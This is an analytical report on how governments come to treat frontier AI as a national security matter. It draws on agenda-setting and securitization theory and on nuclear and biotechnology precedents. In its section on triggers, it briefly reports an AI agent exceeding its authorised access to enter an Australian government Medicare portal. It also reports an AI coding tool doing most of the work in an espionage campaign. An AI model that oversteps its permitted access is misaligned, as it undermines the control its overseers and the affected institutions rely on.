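# How governments come to treat frontier AI as a national security matter: triggers, precedents and institutions up to December 2026

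## How a technology becomes a security matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier labs. Until recently, most governments treated frontier AI much like other commercial software. They have begun to treat it as a security matter, a change that resembles what happened earlier to nuclear physics, genetic engineering and encryption.

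An AI agent is an AI system that, unlike a chatbot that only answers, uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. It can plan, use a browser, run code and adjust to the results, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model, so states have an interest in a lab's computer security. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level of a five-level scale for the protection of weights, drawn up by the Rand Corporation, an American research institute.

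By December 2026 several governments were paying attention to AI as a security matter. On 4 October President Trump named his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The US executive branch has officially called AI "super intelligence" since 29 September. In Canberra on 24 November, Foreign Minister Penny Wong discussed AI alongside the rivalry between the United States and China in an updated account of Australian foreign policy. Britain has had a state institute for studying the dangers of advanced models since November 2023. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having moved from commercial software to strategic national asset. The open questions are what caused this attention, how deep it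 goes and what would deepen it.

### Five signs of security attention

A government can show concern about a technology with anything from a speech to a law with penalties. We use the five signs below to measure how seriously it treats the technology as a security matter. We devised these signs for this report and did not take them from any official or scholarly source.

1. **The head of government acts.** Trump's appointment of Clayton qualifies. A junior minister's speech does not.
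2. **A named body is responsible.** The Super Intelligence Force formally adopted a charter in mid-October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also began work against a 120-day clock and told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
3. **The government assigns money or staff.** This is harder to read from outside. The US Justice Department has a task force of its own, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's note, describes its members as representatives of existing parts of the department, including the FBI. Those are real people, though borrowed ones.
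4. **Officials can test unreleased models.** Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. Australia plans a law that would require independent testing, which may or may not put government staff at the keyboard.
5. **The state can compel.** For 18 days in June 2026 two of America's most capable models went dark worldwide because of the US government, as Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts.

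Voluntary commitments can easily be mistaken for legal requirements. On 3 December the White House announced dates by which the companies in its AI accord would set up controls and hire auditors. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and missing that aim would not in itself break a law.

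The yardstick has two faults. It measures effort, so a government could score highly by putting great effort into a bad policy. It also depends on what outsiders can see, so a secret programme with thousands of staff could score close to zero.

### Four accounts of how attention shifts

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation. He described policymaking as three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to define some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop proposals and argue over whether they are feasible and what they would cost. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and who holds office. Policy changes when the streams meet, and Kingdon called the short period in which they can meet a policy window. Usually an advocate has to join them, someone who has promoted a proposal for years and now has a problem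 to attach it to. The solution therefore often exists before the problem that justifies it, and a grave problem with no ready proposal may produce no change in policy.

Kingdon's account helps explain the sudden movement of autumn 2026 but is weaker on long periods in which nothing happens, including the one before it. If so many variables can move the agenda, it ought to move often, yet in many fields it hardly moves for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses this difficulty alongside the answer that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave in 1993. They described "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who takes part when officials deal with it. While a monopoly holds, alarming news does not move the agenda. American AI policy looks like a case of this. Mint's commentary *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t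 leave workers behind* describes Washington as disengaged from overseeing the industry until very recently.

Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, studied one part of Kingdon's scheme on its own: the jolt that calls attention to a problem. Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" for disasters, but also for a symbol that catches on and for a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm may come, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

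Much of a sudden event's political effect comes from officials and the public learning of it at the same time. Officials have no time to agree on a reassuring explanation first, and outside groups that had been raising the alarm can point to evidence everyone has seen. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate their field, and that interest groups then try either to expand the issue or to contain it. Much of that contest is over what the event meant. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* notes that advocates try to establish their interpretation and use it to argue for changes that would prevent a repeat.

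Many disasters change nothing. Birkland and Schwaeble, in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (2019), say that focusing events, such as disasters, work differently at different times and in different fields. Birkland's 1998 article traces the variation to the event itself and the make-up of the policy community around it. This makes the account much less useful for predicting what a government will do after an accident, because we would need to know who had organised beforehand as well as how bad the accident was.

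Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in 1998, and the group around Buzan and Wæver became known as the Copenhagen School. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the existence of something people value, and the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the case for urgent, exceptional measures. Stritzel (2007) identifies three components: the speech act, the actor who performs it and the audience. A speech act is an utterance that does something by being spoken, like a bet or a promise. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, a student introduction, adds three questions to ask about any such claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom? According to the theory, the audience is more likely to accept the claim if the speaker has authority and follows the familiar form of a security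 argument (a mortal threat, a point of no return, a way out), and if the threat is of a type that people already find threatening.

*Does Security exist outside of the speech act?*, published by E-International Relations, explains that a securitization succeeds or fails depending on whether its audience accepts it. But securitization theory gives little guidance on who the audience is or why it accepts. The essay also objects that the classic version of the theory favours political leaders as speakers. This is a serious limitation for AI, because engineers and company executives have done much of the early talking. A minister will also want to know whether the threat is real, which the theory does not try to settle.

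The fourth account comes from the study of surprise attack. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) asks how a country with so many warnings could have been so unprepared. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, but the evidence was scattered across several agencies, and the true signals were mixed in with far more of what Wohlstetter called noise. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* notes that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as the target. Earlier false alarms had lowered the country's guard, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

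*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* revisits Pearl Harbor and treats the analyst's choice, to alert a superior now or wait for more evidence, as a trade-off between two errors. In the paper's model, the analyst updates her estimates as signals arrive. In a simpler version, let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false alarm. The analyst should give the alert when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, she should give the alert at any probability over 1 per cent. Nearly all warnings about cases close to that threshold will be wrong. Listeners notice, so each false alarm makes the next one more harmful, which raises *F* and therefore the threshold.

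Leaders can accept a warning and still fail to act on it. George and Holl (1997) named this problem in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, which deals with preventing wars and humanitarian crises. Scholars in that field had assumed that better forecasts would bring earlier action, but after forecasts improved, they kept complaining that decision-makers made little use of them. Acting on a warning means doing something expensive or unpopular, and leaders often find it more comfortable to wait.

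The weakness of this approach is that it works backwards from a known catastrophe. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, anyone could tell which intercepted messages had mattered. Officials reading about AI in 2026 are in the same position as officials reading those messages in November 1941, who did not know what was coming.

### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger here is an event or piece of evidence after which a government changes what it does about a technology, whether or not the trigger caused the change. There are five kinds of trigger.

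A *demonstrated capability* shows that a technology can do something dangerous before anyone has used it to do so. In December 2026, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that unreleased models from the two labs had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects information online. An *accident* does harm, or trespasses, without anyone intending it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent exceeded its authorised access during research and got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. An *attack* has a human adversary behind it. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in which, by the company's estimate, its Claude Code tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers may have had links to the Chinese government. UA.News' *人工智能正成为国家安全的威胁* (2026), a Chinese-language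 version of the article on the Australian incident, also describes the campaign.

The remaining two kinds are a *rival's advance*, which raises the fear that somebody else may get there first, and a *warning from insiders*, in which people who know the technology from the laboratory alert those in power. Real events often combine several kinds. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 was an insider's warning about a rival's possible advance. The encryption findings of 2026 were a demonstrated capability, and the government learned of them because the companies disclosed them. Writers on AI also speak of a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger. The term doesn't match any single one of the five kinds, since a warning shot could be an accident, an attack or a demonstration.

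### One software flaw, seen four ways

Suppose a lab's newest model finds a serious flaw in a widely used operating system during an internal test, and the flaw would let an attacker take over a computer remotely. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made this a practical question in the spring of 2026. The lab tells the manufacturer, which prepares a patch, and so far no government has had to act. What else has to be true before a government has to act?

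On Kingdon's account, a software flaw found by an AI model can lead to new policy only if a proposal is ready, perhaps a draft rule requiring labs to submit such models to government testers before release. The politics must also allow it, and an official or adviser must connect the proposal to the flaw while the flaw is still news. That period is short because the problem looks solved once most computers have the fix, even though the model that found the flaw can presumably find others.

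The discovery fits Birkland's definition poorly so far, because it was reported confidentially to a manufacturer and has no victims, whereas he describes an event that everyone learns of together. His definition does include events that only reveal greater harm to come, so the discovery could qualify if it were published. Publication would start the familiar dispute over what the event shows. Critics of the lab would say that criminals may get the next flaw first, while the lab and the manufacturer would say that they found this one, fixed it and proved that the arrangement works. The dispute would go very differently if criminals used the same flaw to shut down a region's hospitals.

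According to the Copenhagen School, a flaw becomes a security matter when somebody with standing describes it as a danger to the power supply or the armed forces, rather than as a product defect, and the people whose consent matters agree. The severity of the flaw has little bearing on this. The people who must agree might be a dozen officials for an emergency order, or a legislature for a statute. Governments can also go only partway in presenting something as a threat. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking and code-making agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). A day later, according to CNA, the White House repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate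 and widespread threat". An audience that hears both statements can reasonably conclude that the matter is technical.

The literature on warning emphasizes the route that news takes to decision-makers. The lab's report has to reach someone who can act, and it has to stand out among the tens of thousands of software flaws that researchers publish every year. That person must also believe the report, although it comes from a company that is selling a product and could gain a reputation for power, and must have an option that looks better than waiting. The fourth sign of attention matters more than it first seems to, because an agency with its own testers can check the claim in days without taking the lab's word.

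The accounts disagree most sharply over whether anyone has to get hurt first. On a strict reading, Birkland requires harm or the vivid prospect of it, while securitization theory requires only a persuasive speaker. Two cases from 2026 support different accounts. The encryption findings led the National Security Agency to issue a public warning on the basis of a capability alone. The order of events in Australia fits Birkland better. The agent entered the Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI told the authorities only in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. The government published 18 recommendations 47 days later, on 10 November, although its investigation had found no compromise of patients' confidential data. Disclosure prompted this response, some three months after the breach. Two cases can't settle the disagreement, and some officials in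 both countries were already worried.

### The events nobody remembers

One objection to this approach is that we forget the many events that did not change policy. Anyone who collects famous turning points will find a striking event before each of them and conclude that striking events change policy. The collection cannot test that conclusion, because it omits the striking events that left policy unchanged.

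Sometimes the definitions themselves introduce the error. Andrew Hoffman and William Ocasio's article *Not All Events Are Attended Equally* (2001), as quoted in *Focussing Events*, defines critical events as dramatic happenings that focus sustained public attention. That definition excludes events that everybody ignored, so the failures are never counted. The word "potential" in Birkland's definition partly corrects this by letting a researcher select candidate events by features such as suddenness and harm before looking at what governments did. Birkland's book covers failures as well as successes.

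Some AI incidents may already have been forgotten. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved a hostile actor, had government agencies among its targets and was automated to a degree that the company believed to be new. By most standards, it should have alarmed governments more than an agent straying into a statistics portal. Yet Trump did not name the head of his task force until eleven months later, after a summer of other incidents. The campaign may still have had an effect by giving officials a reason to draft proposals that they returned to the following year. Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish that kind of indirect effect from no effect.

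Given this objection, precedents can show only which conditions were present when governments acted, and sometimes that a supposedly necessary condition was missing. Nobody has counted the alarming events, so precedents can't give the probability that the next one will produce a response. It helps somewhat to ask the same questions about every case, including those that led to no response: what the signal was, who brought it to people with authority, how long they took to respond, and what they did.

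## Nuclear weapons, 1938 to 1958

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms struck by neutrons broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that the split released an enormous amount of energy, and Frisch named it fission. If each fission also released neutrons that split other atoms, the result would be a self-sustaining chain reaction, which would generate power if controlled and explode if not. On 28 December 1942, President Roosevelt approved the factories that made the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history, covers American events between the discovery of fission and Roosevelt's decision.

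### The physicists try to keep a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

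The discovery of fission made the proposal urgent. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In January 1939 Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

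By mid-March the Columbia group knew that fission released neutrons, and estimated about two per fission. They finished their paper on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to hold the paper. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. But in early April Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, cabled that he would publish. His team found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, so far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and an American press release had wrongly suggested that others had already announced their result.

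His team's next paper, published on 22 April 1939, put the number of neutrons per fission at between three and four (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments. Szilard's campaign had nearly succeeded, and its failure helped start an official programme in Germany, the country he most feared.

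A later attempt to stop publication of fission research succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he had stopped publication in the United States, without any government involvement. France was collapsing at the time, which made his request persuasive. Fermi had by then reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

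### A letter and six thousand dollars

The first approach to the US government came in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet Fermi. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's account of the bomb project, the only outcome was that the Navy expressed interest and asked to hear more.

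Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein. The letter Einstein signed, reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005), is dated 2 August 1939. He told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now looked almost certain and that a bomb was conceivable, though "much less certain". Such a bomb might destroy a port if carried by boat, but could well be too heavy for an aircraft. He did not estimate the cost or say when a bomb might be ready. He asked only for an unofficial go-between who would keep government departments informed, secure uranium ore and help to raise money, partly from private donors.

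Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, delivered the letter on 11 October, 70 days after it was dated. Accounts differ on who caused the delay. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Sachs feared that the letter would be overlooked and waited until he could present it in person. Gosling attributes the wait to Roosevelt, who was preoccupied with events in Europe, where war had broken out in September. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funds, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning.

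Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, with one army officer and one navy officer. It met ten days after Sachs's visit and soon recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The first money, $6,000, came in February 1940, and by November the physicists had spent about $3,200 of it on materials. By November 1941, Smyth reports, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 together, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

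Within five months of reading the letter, Roosevelt had acted on it, and the United States had a named body and some money but still no serious programme. Some of the five signs of attention can therefore appear without a serious programme. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital because the committee followed so quickly, and the committee did give later work an official home. But Roosevelt did not learn from either the letter or the committee what the government would get for its money. The same question applies to any warning from insiders, including the lab employees' letter of July 2026.

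### From a pound of uranium to a plan

In early 1940 Frisch, by then at the University of Birmingham in England, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235, the lighter form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Physicists had mostly been thinking about tons of the natural metal. A lump must exceed a critical size to explode, because in a smaller one too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything.

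Frisch and Peierls, in *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, set the critical radius at 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They estimated that distance at 2.6 centimetres, which gave a radius *r* of 2.1 centimetres. At a density *ρ* of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the mass is

(4/3)π*r*³*ρ* ≈ (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 600 grams.

The reaction would also be fast enough to release a good part of the energy before the metal blew itself apart, because the number of neutrons would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every four billionths of a second.

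Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the mass was far too low because they assumed that a nucleus was about three times as easy to hit as it really is. Correcting this triples the distance a neutron travels before hitting a nucleus, and so triples the radius. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, the mass rises by a factor of 27. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms. The error was still useful because a bomb that had seemed to need a ship to carry it now looked like something a government could make. Frisch and Peierls also argued that no shelter would protect against such a weapon and that the only effective reply was a counter-threat, so Britain should start production even if it never meant to attack with it.

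Their head of department, Marcus Oliphant, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard had the physicist George Thomson convene a group codenamed the MAUD Committee. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on it, so Thomson made them consultants. In Washington that June, Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who took over uranium research, barred foreign-born scientists from the American committee, although such scientists had brought the warning to both governments.

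The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but became convinced that a bomb was possible. It had worked out a method of separating uranium isotopes and asked industrial firms how long this would take. It expected the bomb to fit in a modern bomber, along with the gun that would fire its two halves together.

| | Einstein, August 1939 | Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | MAUD Committee, July 1941 |
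|---|---|---|---|
| Material | A large mass of uranium | About 1 lb of uranium-235 | About 25 lb of uranium-235 |
| Explosive force | Enough to destroy a port | 1,000 tons of dynamite | 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Cost | None given | "Certainly not prohibitive" | About £5 million for a plant making three bombs a month |
| Date | None given | None given | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |

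### Why the British report moved Washington

A draft reached Bush in July 1941, days after he received a second disappointing review from the US National Academy of Sciences. In May the academy's committee, under the physicist Arthur Compton, had predicted radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943, a power source for ships in three or four years, and a bomb at an unknown date, certainly not before 1945. The July review promised no immediate applications. Bush wanted to know whether uranium would matter in a war he expected the United States to enter soon, and the reviews gave him no reason to think it would.

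The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the difference to the British report's content and to who wrote it. The British report contained a plan for making a bomb in time to affect the war, and it came from scientists whom Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt all respected. Those scientists worked for a country that had been at war for nearly two years and had little to gain from pursuing an unrealistic idea. They also reminded the Americans that Germany had discovered fission and had set aside much of a Berlin institute for uranium research.

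Compton's reviewers had forecast more accurately than the MAUD report. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, about the earliest date they had thought possible, and the programme cost over $2 billion, roughly a hundred times the British estimate for a plant. Roosevelt's government nevertheless acted on the MAUD report, whose figures gave officials something specific to check and a decision to make. Bush could now ask Compton how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and how large the explosion would be. On 6 November 1941, Compton's committee estimated a critical mass of between 2 and 100 kilograms, and a cost of $50 million to $100 million to separate enough uranium-235. The mass estimate was imprecise, but the committee, which had not seen the British report, also concluded that a bomb was feasible. It now thought that fission explosives might within a few years become the predominant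 factor in warfare (National Academy of Sciences, 1941).

Bush had not waited for it. On 9 October 1941, about twelve weeks after the draft arrived and six days after Thomson handed Conant the official version, he briefed Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production. Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and the president would find the money. The attack on Pearl Harbor came two months later, so it did not cause the decision, though it removed most of the remaining hesitation.

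The Army Corps of Engineers set up its Manhattan District in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. On 1 December, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building full-scale reactors. The first experimental reactor ran in Chicago the next day. Roosevelt approved the large plants on 28 December, at an initial $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment dates the full industrial effort to the eve of Pearl Harbor, more than a year earlier. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* says that no single decision created the project, which seems right because each step made the next one easier to approve.

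Fear of Germany drove all of this, and it was largely mistaken. German scientists made little progress toward a bomb during the war, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944.

### The state takes ownership

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the public what physicists already knew, that an atomic bomb was possible. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 360 days later, on 1 August 1946. Congress spent much of that time debating whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy, and the Act gave control to civilians.

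The act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissile material, meaning uranium-235, plutonium and anything else that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and of the plants that made it in quantity. No company could patent a nuclear weapon. The act also defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power, unless the commission released them. Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data were secret from the moment somebody thought of them, which is why lawyers later described them as "born secret". In principle, this applied even to the ideas of a physicist with no clearance and no government job.

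The law also cut off Britain, whose scientists had supplied the decisive report five years earlier. In 1954, when companies wanted to build power stations, Congress relaxed parts of the system and let them own reactors. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another decade.

### A filter paper and a hydrogen bomb

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. The air force flew such patrols because a nuclear explosion throws fission products high into the atmosphere, where the wind carries them across borders. Chemists can identify these products and, because each decays at a known rate, work out roughly when the explosion took place. The dust pointed to a Soviet test in late August (the actual date was 29 August). A panel under Vannevar Bush checked the evidence, and Truman announced the finding on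 23 September. That summer the Central Intelligence Agency had still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

The signal led to a dispute over the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to fuse light atoms and can be made far more powerful than a fission bomb alone. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme, but Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950 and ordered the work to continue.

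Truman's decision in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb complicates the lesson of the MAUD report. At the time, nobody had a workable design or a reliable estimate of the cost or completion date. The idea that made the bomb possible came a year later, and the first test took place in November 1952. Truman could act without the kind of plan Roosevelt had needed because he already had a commission, laboratories and a budget, and could begin by giving an order to an existing body. He also had laboratory evidence of the Soviet advance, whereas the German bomb had been only a guess in 1941.

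On the same day, Truman asked for a review of overall American strategy. A group of State and Defense Department officials under Paul Nitze produced it in April as NSC-68, a paper for the National Security Council that called for a rapid and very large military build-up. The paper gave no cost estimate, so Truman asked for one and held off approval. North Korea invaded the South in June, Truman approved the policy at the end of September, and defence spending roughly tripled. Historians still argue over how much of that build-up the Soviet test would have produced without the Korean War. The timing suggests that the test alone would have produced little of it, at least in the short term.

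### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Although the satellite was unarmed and did no harm, a rocket able to put it into orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent. Anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal as it passed overhead. The launch fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. President Eisenhower tried to calm the country but largely failed.

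The following year, the US government created two agencies and expanded its funding for education. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for ambitious military research, at first mainly on space and missiles. ARPA later funded the computer network from which the internet grew. In July Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency built around an existing aeronautics agency. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which put about a billion dollars over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

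The National Defense Education Act fits Kingdon's account very closely. Supporters of federal money for schools had failed in Congress for years because of disputes over racial segregation, church schools and control from Washington. After Sputnik, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott presented their proposals as a response to the satellite. The word "Defense" in the title helped to present student loans as a matter of national survival, and enough of Congress accepted this for the act to pass, as securitization theory describes.

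| Signal | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter delivered, 11 October 1939 | Uranium Committee meets, 21 October 1939 | 10 days |
| Einstein's letter delivered, 11 October 1939 | Roosevelt's decision, 9 October 1941 | 729 days |
| MAUD draft reaches Bush, mid-July 1941 | Roosevelt's decision, 9 October 1941 | about 12 weeks |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 360 days |
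| Soviet test detected, 3 September 1949 | Hydrogen bomb decision, 31 January 1950 | 150 days |
| Soviet test detected, 3 September 1949 | NSC-68 approved, 30 September 1950 | 392 days |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | ARPA, 7 February 1958 | 126 days |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | NASA's founding law, 29 July 1958 | 298 days |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Education act, 2 September 1958 | 333 days |

A president could appoint a committee in days and redirect an existing organisation in four or five months. New laws took ten months to a year, even when the public was alarmed. These intervals depend on the event they are measured from, however. Roosevelt's decision came nearly three years after the discovery of fission.

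### Does the comparison with AI hold?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took over the development of AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. A congressional commission had promoted this idea in 2024 by calling for a Manhattan Project for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a takeover would be wise, but points out that leaving such a technology to private companies departs from how states handled nuclear weapons and space exploration.

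The US government owned the nuclear weapons program, while private companies own the frontier AI labs. This difference was smaller at the start, since private foundations paid for most American fission research in 1939 and 1940. The government stepped in because the work came to need factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which no investor would have funded because their only product was a weapon. Frontier labs have customers and investors, so a president who wants to direct them lacks Roosevelt's simplest means of control, which was being the only one willing to pay.

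A more serious problem for the analogy is that a stolen AI model is easier to use than stolen bomb secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked with Peierls at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and their first test came four years after the American one. A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough suitable chips to run them.

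Those chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium-235. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, which gives governments something physical to count and withhold. But the Atomic Energy Commission owned practically all the fissile material in the United States because the government had produced it. Companies sell chips by the million for ordinary commercial use, and many are already abroad. Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, a rival's training run also leaves no radioactive dust for aircraft to collect.

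The 1946 act also came before there was a civilian nuclear industry to disrupt, whereas offices, schools and hospitals already use frontier AI. Researchers have published much of the science behind it, so a rule that made AI research secret from the moment it was created would require withdrawing published work, including textbooks.

People who still find the comparison apt can grant most of this, because their case rests on what only a state can do. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Rand's finding that it may be impossible to stop determined governments from stealing model weights without state help, so the ease of copying is as much a reason for a government project as an objection to one. She also notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, might allow the government to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a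 frontier model. That would give the government something close to its old monopoly on fissile material without nationalising any company, although lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. Private ownership did not stop the two models from going offline in June 2026.

These arguments show that a government could take control of frontier AI if it were determined enough. They give less reason to think control would last, because the monopoly of 1946 rested on a material that was hard to make, and AI depends on nothing as hard to make. The Manhattan Project also began out of fear of a German bomb, when Germany's program had made little progress, so anyone proposing to repeat it needs better intelligence about the other side than Roosevelt had. The American response to Sputnik may be a closer model. After 1957 the government set up agencies to fund what the market would not and paid to train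 people, but it left most of American science and industry in private hands and did not need to own the technology.

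## Biotechnology, 1973 to 2026

In 1973 the California biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined pieces of DNA from different sources and got bacteria to copy the resulting "recombinant" DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He had planned to put such DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In the summer of 1973, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the task to Berg.

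### A moratorium that held

Berg gathered seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures. It asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the risks: giving bacteria new toxins or drug resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy.

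Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939, which failed when one laboratory in Paris refused to join. The biologists had an easier task because few laboratories had mastered the technique, no company yet sold anything made with it, and nobody feared that an enemy would use the pause to get ahead.

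In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk. Containment was both physical (sealed cabinets and controlled air) and biological (weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these principles on 23 June 1976, 698 days after the letter.

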